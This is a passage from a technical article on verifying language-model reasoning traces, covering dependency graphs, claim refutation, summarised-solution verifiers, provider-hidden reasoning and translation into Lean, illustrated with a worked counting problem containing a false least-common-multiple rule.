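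GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in school-level word problems and 90% in competition problems. Its precision was lower (86% and 69%), so it also listed some steps that weren't needed. These extra premises only add a little text, whereas a missing one can make a sound step look unjustified. At 90% recall, if each of 97 steps has 1.5 links, a typical number in the *ReasoningFlow* graphs, about 15 of the 145 links would be missing. The test also used ordinary short solutions from a small model that doesn't backtrack at length, so links in a long trace are probably harder to find.

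### Following the links back from the answer

Setting aside the steps that the answer doesn't depend on removes most of the errors in a trace. Across three reasoning models and two benchmarks, *ReasoningFlow* found that an average of 79.6% of erroneous steps did not feed into any answer. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, as line 7 does, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A checker that rejects a trace at the first wrong step will therefore usually reject it for a step that no answer depends on.

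A model's own corrections often remove errors, but not reliably. The study looked at steps that a model had explicitly corrected shortly after writing them. The model that judged correctness rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as right. Corrections therefore improve a trace on average, but we can't assume that a replaced step was false or that its replacement is true.

The answer may not depend on the replacement either. Only 20% of the corrected steps led to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. In many of the cases where a correction didn't lead to a correct answer, the model presumably gave up the whole approach later. Finding what the answer depends on therefore requires tracing the links, not just taking the latest version of each step.

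This stage also removes remarks such as "that looks right" and "this seems off", which contain some information about whether a step is correct. Steps with approving remarks were correct 78.1% of the time, those with unsure remarks 66.2%, and those with rejecting remarks 45.6%. The pattern was weaker when GPT-5.1 did the annotation for one of the models. It is useful to give extra attention to kept steps that had doubtful remarks, without showing the remarks to the checker, who might simply agree with them.

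The main danger at this stage is a missing link, which can disconnect every step behind it from the answer. If the link from line 7 to line 8 were missing, the false rule would drop out of the argument and line 8 would appear to have no support. The researchers inspected 30 errors that their graphs showed as unused. A link was missing in 3 of them, and the answer did not use the other 27. That error rate is reasonable for research on many traces, but for a single important decision, someone should read the abandoned steps at least once to see whether any is still needed.

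The links also don't show what caused the model to write a step. *ReasoningFlow* compared its links with a measure of how much the probabilities of a later step change when an earlier step is hidden from the model. This measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. The graph describes the argument as a reader would understand it, which is what's needed to check whether the argument is sound.

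### Checking each step against its premises

With the links in place, Mukherjee and colleagues make three checks. A model first looks for calculation errors in each step by itself, then checks whether the step follows from its premises. Finally, a program goes through the graph and marks every valid step that rests on a faulty one as an accumulation error. In the small trace, "41 − 4 = 37" is an accumulation error because the subtraction is right but the 4 is wrong.

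Checking each step against only its premises identified errors more accurately than showing a model everything written so far, by 6 to 16 percentage points. That gain justifies the extra calls where errors have serious consequences. There is less evidence for longer traces. *ReasoningFlow* gave a model only the steps within two links of the one being checked, then reviewed 153 of the errors the model reported. The reviewers judged 61% to be real errors, 19% to be errors in some sense, and 20% to be false alarms. This precision is much higher than GPT-4-turbo's 37.4% on DeltaBench, though the traces and models differ. The review covered only reported errors, so it cannot measure recall.

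Line 7 is hard for any of these checkers because its calculation is right and its only premise is the problem, which supplies the numbers 4 and 6. The second check would catch the error if the model tested whether the least common multiple of any two even numbers is half their product. A model that only confirmed that 12 is correct would miss it. If the check catches the error, the program will mark lines 8 and 9 as accumulation errors, and the solution will fail even though its answer, 33, is right.

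### Tracking the state of the solution

Some errors are visible only to a reader who knows where the solution stands, such as which cases are still open and what each assumes. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to track this. A language model first translates each step into one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming something, verifying, rejecting, confirming an answer, restating, or none of these. It also rewrites the content in a fixed vocabulary, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" are recorded as the same fact. An ordinary program then replays the operations and builds a tree in which each branch holds the results established so far under its assumptions. Each new step is compared with that tree using eleven definitions of failure, which fall into three groups: repeating work, abandoning a line of reasoning that could still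 succeed, and deducing something that the established results don't support.

In one trace of a logic puzzle about houses, the model Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandoned Case 2, which could still have worked. Step 90 then contradicted the assumption of Case 1, and step 112 correctly rejected that case. A process reward model missed the contradiction at step 90 and flagged step 112 instead. A reader can spot the contradiction only by remembering the assumption made 24 steps earlier.

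Four researchers reviewed flagged steps from such puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that the tree method had flagged, compared with 9% for the process reward model and 11% for a method that flags steps the model wrote with low confidence. Recall was 80%, 9% and 11%, respectively. The gap is large, but the comparison favors the tree method. Recall was measured only against the 44 errors that at least one method had flagged and a reviewer had confirmed, so it leaves out errors that every method missed. The process reward model was also built for mathematics. For detecting repetition, a simple measure of text similarity was about as precise as the tree method (62% against 64%) and found more of the confirmed cases.

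The method also shows which failures lead to wrong answers. About three quarters of the wrong answers rested on a result that the earlier steps did not permit, and the models' own checks caught fewer than a third of such results. This is compatible with the finding that most errors are harmless, because the answer does not depend on the steps that contain them. Some of the remaining wrong answers had no faulty step, but the model had misread a clue or stopped before reaching the goal. A checker should therefore compare the first premises with the original problem, and the last step with what the problem asks for.

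Li and colleagues' approach needs more than the trace, because the program decides whether a branch could still succeed by using the puzzle's known solution, a search over the remaining numbers, or a planner. Nothing comparable exists for most open problems, and the researchers exclude mathematical proof from the method's scope. They also tuned it to a single family of models. At present it is good for studying how models fail on problems with known answers, but less suited to checking answers when the correct one is unknown. It could also miss the false reason in line 7. If the fixed vocabulary can express "the least common multiple is 12" but not general rules, the program will record the true result and omit the reason.

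### Predicting the answer from the graph

Another use of the graph, which takes less compute, is to train a small model to predict from it whether the final answer is right. Jaulmes and Alam split the trace at cue words, then use a small classifier to judge whether earlier text supports or contradicts each new step. They link each step to up to three earlier steps that support it and two that contradict it. A graph attention network, which combines information from linked steps and learns how much weight to give each link, then makes the prediction. Building the graph took at most three minutes per trace on one older graphics processor, with no calls to a large language model.

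They trained and tested the network on 8,000 traces, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. Its average accuracy was 77.0%. On the two models that allow a comparison, it reached 76.6%, against 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that has a language model arrange the trace as a tree. Accuracy varied widely between benchmarks, from 87.6% on programming problems to 72.4% on mathematics and 69.7% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Long traces are more often wrong, and in mathematics a classifier that saw only the length of the trace did better than the graph network for both models (74.1% against 69.9%, and 75.8% against 70.6%).

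The network's success does not come mainly from the structure. When it received the shape of the graph without the meaning of the steps, its accuracy fell to roughly chance on everything except programming problems, where it was between 66% and 70%. A later predictor, in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), beat LCoT2Tree by 2.3 and 2.5 points on graduate-level science questions but reached only 70.5% and 65.4%.

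Scores like these could help decide which answers to check more closely, if they are calibrated. They can't replace checking individual steps, because they don't show where the error is. The small trace would count as a positive example in training because its answer is right, so the network would learn to give similar arguments high scores.

### Reducing a trace to a few claims

Checking every step is slow, and most steps are routine. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the solver list five claims that its answer depends on. The same model then receives the problem and the claims, without the trace or the answer, and tries to refute each claim. It looks for a counterexample, a calculation error, a hidden assumption, or a conflict with the problem or another claim. A claim survives if the model can't refute it,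 but that doesn't prove the claim.

The purpose is to choose between many attempts at the same problem. The usual way is to take the most common answer. Here, each attempt gets a weight instead:

r = (share of claims that survive)ᴹ

where M is the number of claims, normally 5. An attempt whose claims all survive has a weight of 1. With one claim refuted the weight is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and with two refuted it is 0.08. The answer with the highest total weight wins. Xu and colleagues describe this formula as a heuristic, and the weight is not a probability that the attempt is right.

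Suppose eight attempts at the small problem produce the answer 37 five times and 33 three times. A majority vote picks 37. If the checker refutes one claim in each of those five attempts ("exactly 4 numbers are divisible by both"), they weigh about 0.33 each, for a total of 1.64. If every claim in the other three attempts survives, their total is 3, so 33, the correct answer, wins.

The experimenters tested four models on three sets of competition problems and an especially hard set called Apex-shortlist. The table compares a majority vote over 64 attempts with the claim method using 32 attempts and 32 checks. Each cell gives the vote's accuracy, the claim method's accuracy, and the change in tokens.

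| Model | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2026 | CMIMC 2025 | Apex-shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.7% → 88.8%, +33% | 69.7% → 77.3%, +43% | 68.8% → 80.6%, +22% | 33.0% → 40.1%, +48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% → 79.6%, −36% | 72.7% → 73.5%, −40% | 77.5% → 82.2%, −37% | 20.8% → 24.2%, −38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% → 95.0%, 0% | 90.9% → 90.9%, −2% | 95.0% → 97.5%, −2% | 72.9% → 75.5%, −15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% → 87.1%, −24% | 72.7% → 75.4%, −23% | 75.0% → 80.0%, −22% | 24.0% → 27.9%, −22% |

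The method was less accurate than the vote in only one of the sixteen cases, and by less than half a point. It made Gemma much more accurate but used more tokens, while for the two GPT-OSS models it mostly saved tokens. The gains come from the checks. Asking GPT-OSS-20B to list claims lowered the accuracy of a single attempt by 0.7 to 4.6 points, but weighting the answers by the surviving claims then raised the accuracy of the group by 4.5 to 7.0 points.

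These savings are relative to 64 attempts, which already use a great deal of compute. On HMMT 2025, the claim method with GPT-OSS-20B still used about 616,000 tokens per problem, roughly 40 times as many as a single attempt. It also can't produce an answer that none of the attempts reached. Someone with only one trace could still use the extraction and refutation, but the experiment doesn't measure how well the checks work in that case.

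### Whether refuting is easier than constructing

The case for the method is that a correct solution needs every step to be right, while one flaw is enough to refute a claim. Whether this asymmetry makes refutation easier depends on the claim. A single counterexample refutes a general rule, so the numbers 4 and 8 are enough to refute the rule in line 7. But to refute "there are 8 multiples of 12", the checker has to count them, which is the same work as proving it. A claim that some number with a given property exists is harder to refute than to prove, because one example would prove it but refuting it would require a search through all the candidates. Xu and colleagues call the asymmetry a bias built into the method, not a guarantee.

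The reported token counts allow a rough test of whether refuting claims takes fewer tokens than constructing a solution. Assuming that a solution with claims takes about as long to write as one without, GPT-OSS-20B needed about 15,000 tokens for a solution on HMMT 2025 and 4,000 to check its five claims. GPT-OSS-120B needed 7,000 and 4,000. Qwen3.5-27B, however, used about 31,000 tokens for each, and Gemma used 21,000 for a solution and 35,000 for a check. So refuting took no fewer tokens than constructing for two of the four models, and Gemma, which had the largest gains in accuracy, used the most tokens for checking. Gemma may well have been solving the problem again and comparing results, since the checker always sees the problem. In that case, much of the gain would come from the second attempt and little from the claims. A control in which the checker sees only the problem and the final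 answer would help to settle this.

False refutations also reduce the benefit. In eight separate runs of GPT-OSS-20B on the 40 CMIMC problems, the claim method overturned a wrong majority answer 29 times. But the accuracy figures imply that right answers rose only from 247 to 263 out of 320, so the method must also have overturned 13 right majorities. On Apex-shortlist, it corrected 41% of the correctable wrong majorities with 4 attempts, but only 16% with 32.

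*Detection Is Not Enough* gives a stronger reason for caution. Wrong traces failed its altered-question test only 1.84 times as often as right ones, so a failure was weak evidence that a trace was wrong. It could also mean that the program extracted from the trace was unfaithful, or that the model had answered the changed question badly. The paper therefore uses passes to raise a candidate's rank but never uses failures to lower it, which is the opposite of what Xu and colleagues do. Their checks are more direct, so a failure may be stronger evidence, but they don't report how often their checker refutes a true claim. Anyone adopting their method should first measure that rate on solutions known to be right.

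A checker may also stop too soon. *When Verification Fails* (2026) examined claims that turn out to be false only when several conditions are combined. In a set of claims about clinical trials, models that gave the wrong verdict tended to check only the most obvious condition. Asking for a more complete check made the reasoning behind right verdicts more thorough but left the reasoning behind wrong ones about as incomplete as before. A checker may fail in the same way on line 7 by confirming its two true halves and stopping there.

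### When the decisive claim is missing

If a model that had written the small trace were asked for five claims, it would probably list the 25 multiples of 4, the 16 multiples of 6, the least common multiple of 12, the 8 multiples of 12 and the need to subtract the overlap once. All five are true. The list omits the false rule, and the checker never sees the trace, so it can't detect the rule and the trace gets full weight. This outcome is likely because the model is instructed to list claims whose failure would undermine the answer, and the answer, 33, doesn't depend on the false rule.

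The omission helps the method choose the correct answer here. If the three attempts at 33 had listed the false rule and the checker had correctly refuted it, their total weight would have dropped from 3 to 0.98, below the 1.64 for the five attempts at 37, and the wrong answer would have won. The method is designed to select answers, and a high weight is not evidence that the argument behind the answer is sound.

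Omitting a claim does real damage when that claim makes the answer wrong. An attempt with one refuted claim has a weight of 0.33, but if the solver leaves that claim off the list and the others survive, the weight is 1. The solver selects its own claims, so it is unlikely to list an assumption it failed to identify. Technical failures can also inflate the weight. If the output is cut off, the software fills the empty places with blank claims, and it counts any missing verdict as "not refuted", so an attempt can get a high weight because its claims were never tested. It would be safer to exclude such attempts or ask for the claims again.

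Longer lists of claims help to some extent. With GPT-OSS-20B, going from one claim to three raised accuracy by 3.1 to 3.8 points on every benchmark. Going from three to five raised it further on three of them but lowered it by about a point on HMMT 2026. With a single claim, accuracy on HMMT 2025 was 72.5%, below the 75.1% from an unweighted vote over 32 attempts, evidently because one claim misses too much. But the number of claims is also the exponent in the formula, so a longer list changes the penalty as well as the coverage, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

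A better safeguard is to take the claims from the dependency graph instead of asking the solver which ones matter. Every kept step that draws a conclusion supplies a claim, and the claim should include the reason for that conclusion. For example, "the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12" becomes "the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12 because both numbers are even", and a checker can refute the reason. This gives seven claims instead of five for the small trace, and could give dozens for a long one. Anyone who shortens the list should plant errors in a sample of traces and count how many reach the list, because no checker can catch an error that isn't on it.

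## Compressing a trace into a short solution

In compression, a model rewrites the whole trace as a short solution that runs straight from the problem to the answer, and the checker reads only that solution. This takes less compute than building a dependency graph and keeps more of the argument than a list of five claims. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *OPV* to build the Outcome-based Process Verifier, a model that looks for the first wrong step in a summarised solution.

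### How the Outcome-based Process Verifier works

The procedure has four stages, and the researchers went through the last three repeatedly:

1. Summarise each trace as a linear solution.
2. Have the current verifier look for the first wrong step, several times per solution.
3. Send the solutions on which its verdicts vary most to human experts.
4. Retrain the verifier on the experts' labels.

Models in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families wrote the traces, 8 to 12 for each mathematics problem. These models add a short write-up after the trace, which the researchers first tried to use. But the write-ups left out crucial steps, and changing the prompt didn't help. The researchers therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each trace into a solution meant to keep every calculation and case. These solutions average about seven steps.

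The verifier reads the problem and the summary, then writes an explanation and gives the number of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if it finds no error. A good summary contains no abandoned attempts, so stopping at the first error should cause fewer false alarms than on a raw trace.

To choose cases for the experts, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each solution and measured how often it gave its most common verdict. If three of eight runs report an error in step 2, three report no error and two report an error in step 4, the consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. The experts received solutions with a consistency below 0.25 in the first round and below 0.5 in the second. A fifth of their cases came from solutions with high consistency, since a verifier can be consistently wrong.

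Three experts independently judged each solution, using a reference solution. The researchers kept a solution as right only if all three agreed it was right, and as wrong only if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. This produced over 40,000 labelled solutions.

An expert's label gives the location of the error and a short reason, but not a full check that the verifier could imitate. The researchers therefore had the verifier and other models write many checks, kept those that named the same step as the experts, and fine-tuned the verifier on them. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

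R = −1 if the verdict and the label disagree about whether the solution contains an error

R = λᵈ otherwise

Here d is the number of steps between the predicted error and the real one, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, the verifier would earn 1 for naming the exact step, 0.5 for a step one place away, and 0.25 for a step two places away. Correctly accepting a solution earns 1, because d is then 0. The partial credit helps on difficult solutions, where the verifier rarely finds the exact step and would otherwise have little to learn from.

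### The small trace as a summary

A summary of the small trace might look like this:

| Step | Summary | Lines in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | This counts the numbers divisible by both twice | 4 |
| 2 | The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12 | 7 |
| 3 | There are 8 multiples of 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 41 − 8 = 33 | 9 |

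The summary removes the wrong turn through 24 and 37, as intended, but it also removes the false rule. Every step in the table is true and follows from the ones before it, so the verifier should answer −1 and the solution passes. An expert who labelled this summary would also call it right. If step 2 had kept the words "both numbers are even, so the least common multiple is half the product", the correct verdict would be 2.

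The prompt that Wu and colleagues gave the summariser may encourage this kind of loss. They call the input a "standard solution", which suggests the text is correct, and ask for a solution without logical gaps while forbidding any new content. A model can meet both requirements when the original argument is sound, but when the original gives a bad reason, the easiest way to avoid a gap is to drop or replace that reason.

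Even a summary that kept the false rule might pass, because the experts had instructions to accept "flawed but tolerable" steps, meaning ones that two or three sentences could fix, and line 7 needs only one. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether a solution basically works, but poor for finding out whether the model uses a false rule.

Other summarising methods remove more because they have a different purpose. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) prompts for only the "most important conclusion or core logical outcome" of each attempt, which would reduce line 7 to the number 12. That may be enough for a solver that only has to continue from a summary of its own work, as in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), but a checker needs the reason as well.

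### How well the verifier finds errors

Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on about 2,200 summarised solutions, roughly half of them wrong. Without a reference solution, it reached an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contained any error, compared with 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger general-purpose model. When the models also had to identify the exact step containing the error, the verifier scored 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 67.3.

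These F1 scores measure how well a verifier identifies correct solutions, so they can't be compared directly with the error-finding scores in earlier sections. The detailed results imply that the verifier caught about 85% of wrong solutions and rejected 19% of correct ones. Qwen3-Max-Preview caught 72% and rejected 21%. If 80% of solutions were correct, 4.4% of those the verifier accepted would be wrong, compared with 8.2% for Qwen. The verifier's rejection rate for correct solutions rose from 9% on high-school competition problems to 27.5% on undergraduate problems.

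The starting model had an F1 of 75.5. The first round of training left this almost unchanged at 75.4, but it rose to 79.0 after the second round and 83.1 by the end. Reinforcement learning contributed between 2.0 and 5.2 points of the final score, depending on the level. On ProcessBench, an older set of solutions by models that don't write long traces, the finished verifier did no better than the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (93.8 against 94.2). So the training seems to help mainly with subtler errors.

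The test solutions came from the same summariser as the training data and were labelled under the same rules, which favours the trained verifier. For instance, it could have learned the experts' tolerance for small flaws. But that should lead to fewer false alarms, and the two models have nearly the same false alarm rate. They differ mostly in the errors they catch.

These results don't show how much compression helps, because both models read summaries, and Wu and colleagues never compared the same checker's performance on raw traces and their summaries. The labels also describe the summary, not the trace, so the 85% applies only to errors that survived summarising. If 70% of wrong solutions kept their error in the summary, as in the invented translator example, the verifier would reject only about 65% of the solver's wrong solutions (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.19). A planted-error audit could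 measure how often errors actually survive.

Compression should still help somewhat. At the 2% false alarm rate per step from the earlier example, a checker would reject 13% of sound solutions with seven steps, compared with 86% of those with 97. The real improvement is probably smaller, because each step of a summary covers more reasoning and is harder to judge. People also have less to read, and it is hard to imagine three experts labelling each of 40,000 raw traces.

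The more checks a model checker makes, the more tokens compression saves. Suppose a trace has 4,400 tokens, about the DeltaBench average, and its summary has 700. Checking the raw trace once takes 4,400 tokens, while reading the trace, writing the summary and checking it once takes 5,800. With eight checks, the totals are 35,200 for the raw trace and 10,700 for the summary. These figures leave out the checker's own reasoning, which may well use the most tokens.

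### Auditing training data and choosing answers

Wu and colleagues also ran the verifier on a public dataset of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which its creators had filtered only by final answer. The verifier checked 674,000 mathematical solutions eight times each and flagged the 53,700 (8%) in which it reported an error at least six times. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and upheld 44 of the flags (88%). This suggests that about 7% of the dataset contains faulty reasoning, though with a sample of 50, the figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 7.5%. The estimate is a minimum because it excludes any errors in unflagged solutions, which the experts did not review.

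Seven percent is well above the "extremely rare" rate that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reported for MATH-500. One reason may be that 19 of the 44 confirmed errors were changes to the problem or added conditions, which a comparison with a reference solution could miss.

To save compute, this audit used the solver's own write-ups instead of new summaries. In 2 of the 50 cases, the solution was correct but the write-up left a logical gap, which the verifier flagged. The other 4 wrongly flagged solutions were completely correct.

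One of the flagged solutions shows how hard a gap can be to interpret. The task was to minimise an expression in three positive numbers a, b and c, where a + b is at most c. The write-up set a equal to b because the problem is symmetric in a and b, found a minimum of 297/8, and stated without proof that every other choice gives a larger value. The verifier objected to the unproved assumption. That is a fair objection to the write-up, but the trace may contain the missing proof, and a checker that sees only the write-up can't tell.

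The verifier can also help choose between several attempts at a problem. The vote works like the one in the claim method, except that each attempt's weight is the share of checks it passes. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy was 55.2% for a single attempt and 73.3% with this vote, using 64 attempts per problem and 64 checks per attempt. An ordinary majority vote over the same attempts reached 66.6%, so the verifier added 6.7 points, or two problems. With 8 attempts and 16 checks of each, it added between 1.6 and 7.8 points for seven different solvers, with the largest gains for the weaker ones. These tests also used the solvers' own write-ups, so they are weak evidence of the value of rewriting a trace.

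### Are shorter traces easier to check?

If short solutions are easier to check, it might make sense to use a model that writes short traces in the first place. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides evidence on this by measuring transfer utility, which is how much a partial trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer.

They took traces that had reached the right answer and cut each one off after every third sentence. A weak model received the problem and the partial trace and had up to 1,024 tokens to finish the job. If μ(x) is the share of right answers when the weak model has seen the first x% of a trace, then

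transfer utility = the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, ..., 100

A high score means the weak model often succeeds without seeing the whole trace. Scores are averaged over two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. A separate measure records how evenly spread the points are where the weak model first succeeds, so a trace that just puts the answer in the first line doesn't score well on it.

With the small trace, a weak model given only lines 1 to 3 would probably answer 41. After line 6 it might work out the least common multiple itself, and after line 9 it could copy the 33. If the last two attempts succeeded, the trace would score 2/3. Line 7 would also help the model, because its false rule supplies the 12 the model needs. Transfer utility therefore measures whether a trace is useful to a weaker model, not whether its argument is sound.

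Roytburg and colleagues studied 84,396 traces by 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and write in their abstract that traces from the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest.

Their own ranking only partly supports this. GPT-OSS-120B has the highest accuracy (81%) and comes eleventh for transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie at 70% accuracy behind the two GPT-OSS models, come first and third for transfer utility. Magistral-Small comes last, though it is seventh for accuracy. Across the 12 overall ranks, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The reported correlation of −0.39 has a confidence interval of −0.42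 to −0.36, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from having only 12 models. These results don't show that more accurate models are generally harder to follow.

Transfer utility is much more strongly related to trace length. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68, and the overall ranks give about 0.80. Part of this could be an artefact, because if a model finds the answer early and spends half its trace rechecking it, most of the partial traces will contain the answer. To test for this, the researchers repeated the ranking using only partial traces in which the answer had not yet appeared. The new rankings agreed fairly well with the old ones (average correlation 0.84), so long traces seem to help weak models partly because they show more of the work.

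The researchers also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, because a trace can help a weak model continue without helping it check the reasoning. Some of the wrong traces contained an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted. Others were failed attempts by the models that wrote the traces, on problems that most of those models got wrong. The table shows the share of wrong traces that Phi-3-Mini caught for five of those models.

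| Model that wrote the trace | Overall transfer rank | MATH, planted errors | MATH, own errors | GPQA, own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 87.7% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 82.6% | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 75.5% | 84.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 77.2% | 34.9% | 25.4% |
| Magistral-Small | 12 | 70.4% | 53.0% | 24.2% |

In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was generally better at checking traces with high transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the checker's F1 was 0.85 for planted errors and 0.81 for the models' own errors, falling to 0.75 and 0.58 after controlling for length. Phi-3-Mini could solve only 21% of the mathematics problems alone, so the traces must have helped it.

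GPT-OSS-120B's writing style may not be the main reason for the low figure on its own errors. A strong model's own mistakes are probably subtler. When Gemini planted errors in each solver's traces for the same problems, Phi-3-Mini caught 77.2% of those in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, not far below the figure for DeepSeek-R1. However, planted errors bias the results the other way, in favor of long traces that repeat their results. Gemini changed as little as possible, so such a trace is more likely to contradict the planted error somewhere.

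On the science questions the pattern reversed. Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong traces and about a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's. Overall it was close to guessing, because checking these questions requires facts that a small model doesn't have. Such a checker may accept an answer because the trace is long and thorough, though the correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for length. Even in mathematics the checker has to be competent. The smallest one, Llama-3.2-1B, did no better than chance, and with planted errors its F1 was lower for traces with high transfer utility.

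These results are all correlations across about a dozen models, and Roytburg and colleagues don't claim that raising transfer utility would make traces easier to check. But together with the gaps in the solvers' own write-ups, the correlations are a good reason not to treat brevity as a goal in itself. A trace can be short because it leaves out repetition and abandoned attempts, or because it leaves out steps that were obvious to the writer but aren't to the checker. A summariser should cut the repetition and abandoned attempts, and keep every reason, case and calculation that the answer depends on. To find the right length, one could start with a full derivation, shorten it in stages, and stop when the checker begins to miss planted errors that it caught before.

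### When the provider shows only a summary

Providers of many commercial models never show users the raw trace, so users can't choose whether it is compressed. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the thinking text that developers receive is always a summary written by a different model from the one they are using. On newer Claude models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an earlier version of the documentation, describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 as still returning its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries.

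OpenAI's current developer guide likewise states that the API does not return the raw reasoning. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as OpenAI's reason for showing only summaries. Users of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw trace, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that users of OpenAI's hosted models cannot.

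A checker can conclude little about a hidden trace from such a summary. Even if every step in the summary is sound, the trace may contain a false rule like the one in line 7. If the summary contains an error, either the solver or the summarising model may have made it. If a justification is missing, it may be missing from the trace or only from the summary. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the summary with the trace, which the user can't see. The user also can't plant errors in a hidden trace to measure how many survive. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the ideas that matter to someone following along may not include the reason a checker needs.

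A missing summary isn't a reliable sign of how much the model reasoned either, because the software may have left it out. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf explains that o3 was known to omit summaries under certain conditions, particularly when a request included tools. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the user JD42 reported that one of the summary settings had stopped returning anything.

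The number of hidden tokens is more useful. OpenAI reports it with each response, and Anthropic bills for the full thinking rather than the summary. If a 300-token summary replaces 15,000 tokens of reasoning, it leaves out at least 98% of the text. Much of that may be repetition, but the user can't know how much.

A summary can still be worth checking as an argument. Anthropic's documentation gives an example where Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists three divisions with their remainders, ending in a remainder of 0, and gives the answer 21. Anyone can confirm the three equations and see that the answer follows, whatever the hidden trace contained. This works because the calculation is short enough for the summary to include every step, which usually isn't possible for long traces.

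For harder problems, it is better to ask the model for a complete solution in its response, with a reason for every step, and to check that. The request should be for a justification of the answer, not a copy of the hidden reasoning, which some Claude models may refuse to give. If the solution gives the least common multiple as 12, the checker can ask why. A correct reply would show that the model can justify the number, though it may have found it using the false rule. Also asking for the least common multiple of 4 and 8 would test the rule better.

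## Translating steps into a formal language

A written justification still needs a reader who can judge it. A program can check an argument much more strictly, but only in a formal language, so someone has to translate the solution first. Researchers call this autoformalization when a model does it. The program checks only the translation, which may differ from what the solver wrote, so most of the difficulty lies in translating the solution.

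### What a formal check guarantees

A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks that a statement follows from the axioms of mathematics and a set of definitions. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the mathematician Tom Hales wanted one because referees could not certify his proof about packing spheres as a whole, even after years of review. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. Lean's guarantee is very strong, as long as the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

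A logic solver takes premises and a conclusion and checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they couldn't, the conclusion follows. But the solver doesn't check whether the premises are true. From the false premise "the least common multiple of two even numbers is half their product", it would correctly derive that the least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12.

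A compiler checks that code is well formed, and running the code shows whether a calculation gives the stated result. Running it would confirm that 4 × 6 / 2 is 12, but not that halving the product is the right calculation.

None of these programs can check whether the formal text means the same thing as the original step. Line 2 of the small trace counts the multiples of 6 up to 100, and a translator might write it as "100 / 6 = 16". In Lean, that is true for natural numbers, where division rounds down, and false for real numbers. Lean will check either version correctly, but choosing between them requires reading the original step.

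### Three ways to translate line 7

Line 7 of the trace reads "Both numbers are even, so the least common multiple is half the product, 12." A translator could turn this into at least three different statements.

| Translation | Result in Lean | Exposes the false rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The least common multiple of 4 and 6 is 12 | Provable | No |
| If 4 and 6 are even, their least common multiple is 12 | Provable | No |
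| For all even numbers a and b, the least common multiple is ab/2 | False, since a = 4 and b = 8 is a counterexample | Yes |

Without their proofs, the first and last look like this in Lean:

```
theorem line7_number : Nat.lcm 4 6 = 12

theorem line7_rule (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Nat.lcm a b = a * b / 2
```

The translation in the middle row looks the most faithful because it keeps the solver's reason. Lean accepts it anyway, since the conclusion is true regardless of the premises and a proof doesn't have to use all of them. An unused premise is a warning sign, but it doesn't make the statement false.

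A step's claim about particular numbers can be true even when the general rule behind it is false. When a step gives a reason, it is safer to have the translator also write out the rule behind it, with variables in place of the numbers, and to check that rule separately.

Here the translator has to judge what the solver meant. The rule is true for even numbers whose halves have no common factor, and the halves of 4 and 6 are 2 and 3. A generous translator could add that condition, and Lean would then accept the rule. A strict translator would leave it out, because nothing in line 7 suggests the solver knew about it.

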